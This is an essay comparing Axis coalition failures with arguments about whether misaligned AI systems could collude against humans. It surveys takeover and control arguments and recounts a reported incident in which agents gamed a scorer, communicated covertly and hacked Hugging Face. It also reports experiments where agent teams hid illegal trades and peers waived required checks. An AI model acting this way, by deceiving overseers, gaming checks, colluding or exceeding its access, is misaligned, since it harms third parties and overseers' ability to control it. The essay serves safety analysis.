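Mahoney (2023), in *How Friends Fight*, questions whether battlefield success is enough. A unified command may help a coalition fight well without creating the political conditions the coalition needs to succeed. If Hitler and Mussolini had given Kesselring full authority in 1942, he would probably have taken Malta first, but he could not have made Hitler care more about the Mediterranean than about Russia.

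### How the separate wars helped one another

Dülffer argues that the Axis powers' separate wars reinforced one another by dividing the enemy's forces. Japan could expand into Southeast Asia only after Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands and weakened Britain. Mussolini could not have begun his parallel war without German victories. After 1941 Germany benefited too, because the Americans sent more of their strength to the Pacific than their "Germany first" policy implied. Dülffer also thinks that the combined challenge delayed the defeat of all three.

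The evidence that Germany and Japan helped each other by dividing their enemies' forces is strong up to 1942. Britain could not spare enough ships and modern aircraft to defend Malaya while it was fighting in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, and in 1942 the United States sent much of its army to the Pacific. Germany and Japan did not have to share plans or secrets to divide their enemies in this way, and the Allies could not prevent it by reading the telegrams of Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin.

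Dülffer acknowledges that the benefit did not come directly from the alliance. Japan would have noticed the fall of France without a treaty. The benefit also depended on timing that nobody controlled. Japan's attack in December 1941 came too late to keep Soviet divisions away from Moscow, and Japanese carriers left the Indian Ocean weeks before Rommel began his offensive in Libya. The Axis powers' independence also helped their enemies, since Japan let American cargo through to Vladivostok and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union cut the railway that had carried German goods to Asia.

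Dividing the enemy's forces was most useful while those forces were small. By 1944 the Americans had enough ships and men to fight across both oceans. They landed in Normandy with the British and Canadians on 6 June, and on Saipan, within bombing range of Japan, nine days later.

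## Whether separate AI systems could coordinate against humans

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about whether separate misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend, could combine against people. Such systems might be built by different companies and have different aims, but all stand to gain from escaping human control. They might still fail to work together, as Germany, Japan and Italy failed to combine against the Allies.

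Whether misaligned AI systems would cooperate with each other affects how people could protect themselves. If they would not, people could use one to check another, or rely on a balance of power among them. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a world with several AI powers is likely to be safer for humanity than a world with one. But if the systems would cooperate, a second one might not make anyone safer.

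The writers on AI discussed below say almost nothing about the Axis. A commenter in one online argument mentioned it in passing as an example of a coalition of convenience. The cause-by-cause comparison later in this section does not come from these writers. It also relies on three governments, which are a very small sample for predicting how AI systems will behave.

### The case that they would combine

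In an early argument, *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder for the owners to control their employees. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to two AI systems, which could create a third system to pursue their goals together.

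If each system's aims take the form of a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, the new system could maximise a weighted sum, such as 60 per cent of the first system's score plus 40 per cent of the second's. The two would bargain over the weights, build the new system where both could watch, transfer their resources to it in stages and shut down. Afterwards neither would have an ally that could cheat it, whereas Hitler and Mussolini had no way of merging like this.

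In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could be fairly safe among much more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai argues that systems that can merge would not need laws among themselves, so they would have no reason to preserve ours. He adds that a system designed to let people shut it down could probably not merge with one that was not, which would put safe systems at a disadvantage against unsafe ones.

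Merging is far beyond today's AI systems. A language model has no written utility function to combine with another's, and nobody can reliably read its aims from the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Systems might also find it difficult to agree on how much weight each one's aims should get, because one could threaten to do damage unless it got a larger share. Dai's argument is therefore mainly about much more advanced systems. The ability to coordinate may improve gradually before such systems exist, which would give people some chance to notice.

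On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky makes a simpler argument about numbers. He estimates that whoever trains the first AI system with human-level abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If such systems had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate, he writes, it would not help that many companies and governments had their own AI systems. But Karnofsky assumes this coordination to ask what would follow from it. Replying to a reader, he says it is unclear whether AI systems would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans, though he thinks the probability is "at least reasonably high" if developers build them all in very similar ways.

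Systems might also act together without an agreement. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Paul Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one misbehaves, the others stop it. But if developers have trained them all in similar ways, they may all have the same fault, and then each would gain from joining a takeover only if enough of the others joined too.

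Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable outcomes. Either every system behaves well because it expects the others to crush any rebellion, or every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel too. Suppose a system gains 1 point from a successful takeover and loses 4 from a failed one, because people would shut it down. It should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 80 per cent. A war or another shock could make success look more likely to a few systems, and their rebellion would then make it look more likely to the rest.

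Mussolini reasoned in much the same way in June 1940. He joined the war because he thought France had already lost, and he didn't need a joint plan with Hitler to do so. Christiano puts the chance of outcomes like the one in his scenario in the tens of per cent, but he does not present that scenario as the most likely future.

Others who expect AI systems to combine against humans point out that human rivals often combine against someone weaker. The European powers fought each other for centuries, yet divided most of Africa among themselves with little fighting. One explanation is that they negotiated with each other far more often than with the peoples they colonised, and shared far more background. An African ruler who tried to play one power off against another could find that the two had already discussed his offer and made a better deal with each other. On this view, people who tried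 to set AI systems against each other would be in the same position, because the systems could exchange many offers in the time a person took to read one.

The colonial comparison is good evidence that mutual hostility does not always prevent an alliance. The Axis powers also divided territory fairly easily, but this did not help them much because their enemies were stronger and could be beaten only by pooling resources and coordinating attacks. The colonial powers seldom had to do that. AI systems much stronger than humanity might only need to avoid fighting one another, while weaker ones would need the sort of joint strategy that the Axis never had.

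### The case that they need not

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has been the main critic of the idea that AI systems would inevitably collude. Drexler writes that many researchers think of AI safety as the problem of controlling a single superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. When someone suggests using several systems, they reply that the systems would collude and act as one. Drexler proposes "open agencies", in which people combine several AI systems to do a large task instead of handing it to one opaque agent. In a later exchange, he stresses that his argument about collusion does not depend on limiting how intelligent the systems are.

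Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied to Drexler online. He wrote that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it takes "a certain hubris" to imagine that people could make them betray each other. Each system could model how the others think and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People could not join in because they could not predict the systems well enough or show that they themselves were reliable.

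Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach should require something like a theorem, and that Yudkowsky had only made a general claim about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that people might be able to keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that such systems could do enough to stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler thought they could, because they might be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences, and people could use them to build those defences before any hostile system was ready.

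Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different kinds of systems. Drexler means systems that perform a limited task very well and have no lasting aims, while Yudkowsky means agents that care about the future of the world. Drexler is right that intelligence alone gives a system no reason to collude. But AI companies now train systems that use software tools and work through a task in many steps, and these agents are a little closer to what Yudkowsky describes.

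### Slow communication

Slow communication is the Axis powers' problem least likely to affect AI systems. The commissions of the Tripartite Pact required five days' notice of any topic, while AI agents that can reach the same server can exchange messages in seconds without interpreters.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, were working on cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can affect. OpenAI says its agents are meant to remain isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation. But these agents found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

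OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the board. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, writes in a summary of the investigation that more than fifty agents had posted within a few hours of the first message, and that 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents do not appear to have been trying to harm Hugging Face or to escape from OpenAI. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents most often joined the group to learn how an automated scorer graded the tasks, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing resources that the group could share. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent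 investigation* said the investigators' report put the share at about 30 to 40 per cent.

Some agents also gave up their own runs to help others. They had found answers by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for it. Other agents recruited them to end their runs early to gather information for the rest. Germany and Japan seldom accepted comparable losses for each other's benefit. Luo, Fu and colleagues, whose own experiments appear below, note that OpenAI listed the agents' adoption of one another's goals as one of the causes of the incident.

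However, these agents all belonged to OpenAI, and nearly all were copies of one model, which the investigators called the "highly-persistent internal model". Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Each agent had its own task, but one agent's success took nothing away from another's. They were more like soldiers in one army than three governments fighting separate wars. The incident is good evidence that many copies of a model can organise themselves quickly, but very weak evidence that models from competing developers would do the same.

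The investigation also had important limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. But the behaviour had begun more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, so could not test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. One of them still calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

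Fast communication alone would not have saved the Axis, since Hitler hid Barbarossa from Matsuoka even when they met. AI systems that can communicate quickly might or might not share the information that matters.

### Secrecy

Hitler could hide Barbarossa because the Japanese had no way to find out what he had decided. Some people who expect AI systems to cooperate think the systems would find this kind of concealment very hard. Two systems might inspect each other's code and confirm what each would do. Very capable systems might also come to reason in similar ways, so each could predict the other by examining itself.

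Copies of the same model already have something like this advantage, since each can expect another copy to respond much as it would. But developers guard their models closely, so one company's system would normally have no access to a rival's. Even with access, it would have to interpret a mass of numbers that researchers still struggle to understand. The rival might offer proof that it was trustworthy, but a system clever enough to do that might also be able to fake the proof. In the near future at least, an AI system could probably surprise a rival much as Mussolini surprised Hitler by invading Greece.

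The Axis powers also failed to keep secrets from their enemies, and the Americans learned a great deal about Hitler's intentions from Oshima's telegrams. People currently have a similar advantage over AI agents, because the agents write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language and developers can store it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents tried to alter records of their cheating but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the automated scorer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, although they did not prevent it in the research environment.

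People don't have time to read so much text, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts, including the model that had played a small part in the attack. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, they describe an analysis agent that failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, though they found no evidence that it had done so on purpose. Even so, the Allies translated Oshima's telegrams themselves, while the investigators depended partly on a model that had been involved in the attack. Future systems might also hide messages inside text that looks harmless, and people would then lose much of the advantage they get from reading what the systems write.

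A recent experiment suggests that groups of agents are more likely than single agents to keep a secret from the people they work for. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the job of managing a firm's investments in a simulation. The models received a public recommendation to hold a company's shares and an illegal tip about a coming merger. They decided whether to trade, then explained the decision to a manager and answered her follow-up question. They had no instructions to use the tip, hide it or coordinate a deception. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes three divided it, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy and one making the trade.

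The experimenters tested seven openly available models under twenty combinations of instructions and pressure, with 100 trials for each arrangement.

| Share of all runs | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the illegal tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |

When the firm's survival was at stake, teams kept up the deception in 87 per cent of runs. Onyame and colleagues describe shared cover stories among the agents, but collusion may not explain all of the increase. Dividing a decision among three agents could make misconduct easier even if they had no agreement, since the first only passes on a tip and the last only follows a recommendation. The experimenters also tested one model at a time, and all three agents worked for the same firm. The results are therefore better evidence about misconduct within an organisation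 than about alliances between rivals.

### Conflicting aims

The most important reason the Axis powers had no joint strategy was probably that they had different main enemies. Misaligned AI systems might be better placed to coordinate, because people who could shut them down or retrain them would be an obstacle to all of them, whatever each was trying to achieve. A common enemy held Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union together in much the same way.

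AI systems with different aims need not be enemies. Suppose that two systems each value controlling the world's resources at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people shut both of them down, each gets 0. If the systems defeat humanity together and toss a coin for the resources, each can expect 0.5. Both should prefer the second outcome, even though their aims have nothing in common.

The result changes if each system's aims make the other's success worse than a shutdown of both. If each scores 1 for winning, −1 if the other wins and 0 if people shut both down, the coin toss is worth 0 on average, the same as a shutdown, and neither has any reason to join the other. Such exactly opposed aims seem unlikely to arise by accident, and developers do not know how to set a model's aims precisely enough to create them.

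The coin toss leaves out what happens afterwards. Two systems that both want everything have a reason to cooperate against humans, but either may turn on the other as soon as it is strong enough. A system that expects to lose that later fight might do better by siding with humans, who might leave it something. Some systems might also share many human aims. The commenter who mentioned the Axis expected humans and the friendlier systems to form one coalition and the less friendly systems to form another.

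Some misaligned systems would also have no need to defeat humanity. Christiano's example is a system whose only goal is to control its own computer for thirty seconds. It would cause a small, local failure and might not need allies. If such goals are common, AI systems would share an enemy much less often than the strongest arguments that they would collude assume.

None of the recent evidence properly tests whether separate AI systems with competing goals could coordinate against humans. The agents in the Hugging Face attack could all succeed together, and the trading agents worked for the same employer. A better experiment would pair models from different developers, give them goals that only one of them could achieve, and then offer both a chance to gain at their human supervisor's expense.

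### Promises that could not be trusted

Two systems with a common enemy would still face the commitment problem, since each might gain by breaking its promise once the enemy was gone. Merging would solve this if it were possible. A gradual exchange could also help, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union, and AI systems could make such exchanges in very small, quick steps. But an attack on human control might have to come all at once to succeed. In that case, the systems would have to trust one another about what came next.

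The best analysis of commitment in this area, Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, concerns bargains between AI systems and people. It starts from a standard theory in political science, which treats war as a failure to bargain. Suppose AI systems and people are competing for a pot of resources, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot. Each side can then expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each side more than that.

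Goldstein argues that AI systems and people may still miss such bargains. They may disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and such a war has never happened. The AI side may also be growing stronger. If its chance of winning were about to rise from 50 to 90 per cent, it could soon expect 72 per cent from a war and would accept nothing less, leaving people at most 28 per cent. People would do better to fight now for an expected 40 per cent, unless the systems could credibly promise not to use their future strength. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI ability would make this problem worse than it usually is between states.

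The same reasoning should apply between two AI systems. If one developer's system were improving much faster than another's, the other would have good reason to doubt its promises about dividing the gains after a joint victory. Hitler and Mussolini had a mild version of this problem, since Italy's bargaining position became much weaker once it depended on German troops. The balance between AI systems might shift in months. This seems one of the better reasons to think rival systems would struggle to form a lasting alliance, though it applies less to copies that receive the same upgrades.

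Goldstein also points out that enemies often limit wars by stopping at obvious places, such as a coastline, without discussing it. He worries that few stopping places would be obvious to both AI systems and people. Two AI systems trained on similar data might have more of them in common with each other than with people, which would make tacit bargains between the two systems easier.

Agents can even cooperate without promising anything, if each learns separately that cooperating benefits it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game that Shi and colleagues devised earlier that year. In each of ten rounds, two agents each do a task and then accept or reject the other's work. Under the rule, an agent should accept only after reading the other's complete work log. But a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that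 follows the rule has to reject every time.

The agents then see whether each verdict matched the quality of the work, and get 10 points for each match. The other agent's work is correct about 87 per cent of the time, so accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule therefore repeatedly sees that its verdict was wrong. It never accepts without the log in the first round, but after a few rounds it usually writes itself a note relaxing the rule, and soon both agents are approving work that neither has checked.

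Shi and colleagues found that both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of games across ten models. Luo and colleagues report that, in a smaller set of games, the share of rounds in which this happened ranged from 14 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 82 per cent.

"Collusion" is perhaps a little strong, because the agents had no hidden plan, their two verdicts added to one shared score, and the game rewarded them for breaking its own rule. But the result is a realistic warning for anyone who wants AI systems to check each other's work, because the checking failed without a conspiracy. It also failed faster than the history of the Axis might suggest. Germany and Japan had years of contact and never learned to rely on each other, partly because the feedback they got was mostly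 bad.

Luo and colleagues ran both agents in each pair on the same model, so they, like Onyame and colleagues, did not test whether models from different developers would cooperate. The incentives in the checking game do not depend on the two agents being identical, and a pair of different models might well learn the same habit. That would be useful to know, but it would still show cooperation between agents whose interests do not conflict.

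### A partner who can be bought off

The Allies weakened the Axis by giving Italy a way out in September 1943. People might try something similar with AI systems by offering one a reward for exposing the others. If people would shut down every system they caught conspiring, a system that suspected its partners of informing on it would have a strong reason to inform first.

A conspiracy among AI systems is easier to expose when it has many members who decide independently. If each of twenty systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting an offer to expose the conspiracy, the chance that at least one accepts is about 64 per cent. If all twenty are copies that respond identically, the chance is only 5 per cent. Using different models from different developers would therefore make a conspiracy much easier to break, which is a point in Drexler's favour. But real systems would fall between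 these two cases, because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text.

The Hugging Face attack offers a little evidence about individual agents. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board did not join the attack. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it was looking at "malicious activity" and should avoid it. The quoted passage does not mention warning anyone, and an agent that only stays out is less useful to people than one that reports the others. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI had not offered the agents a reward for reporting, so the incident does not test how well such an offer would work.

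People would also have to make an offer that an AI system could believe. On Goldstein's argument, they may struggle to commit to such a bargain because they could later switch off or retrain the system. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. This was a reasonable precaution, but one participant in the LessWrong discussion worried that it might teach future systems that they will be erased if they are caught. The Allies created a similar difficulty when they demanded unconditional surrender, which gave Germany little reason to leave the war early. They could still persuade Italy to change sides because Badoglio's government expected better treatment if it did. A misaligned system would need some comparable reason to expect good treatment.

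Developers can also train one of the partners, which the Allies could not do. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to judge work by the evidence it had received, and also rewarded it for solving its own tasks. In pairs of trained agents, the share of rounds in which both accepted work without the log fell from 65 to 1 per cent. The share was 8.5 per cent when only one agent was trained. The untrained agent still broke the rule about as often as before, but collusion required both agents to break it.

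Training also helped in the trading simulation. After Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty unrelated to investment, the rate of illegal trades by teams fell from 68 to 37 per cent. A second method, which used a smaller honest model to correct a larger one, cut sustained deception from 80 to 3 per cent in one of the hardest settings. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters knew what misconduct to look for. Such training is less certain to work in a system that could recognise a test and had something to gain by passing it.

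### Harm without a common plan

Misaligned AI systems might endanger people even if they failed to coordinate. Dülffer argues that the Axis powers helped one another, without planning to, by dividing their enemies' forces. Several AI systems could help one another in the same way if they caused trouble at about the same time. Engineers dealing with one system's attack on a power grid would have less time to notice another system copying itself to new servers.

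Goldstein suggests that poorly coordinated AI systems might still disrupt a government through something like guerrilla warfare, especially in a weak state. In Christiano's cascade, each system acts for itself when it sees that people are losing control. Neither scenario requires shared plans or trust, and arresting leaders or intercepting messages would not stop either one.

But this unplanned help was worth less to the Axis once the Americans had enough ships and troops for both oceans. People facing several uncoordinated AI systems would similarly be safer with spare capacity, such as enough trained staff to handle many incidents at once and essential services that could run without AI.
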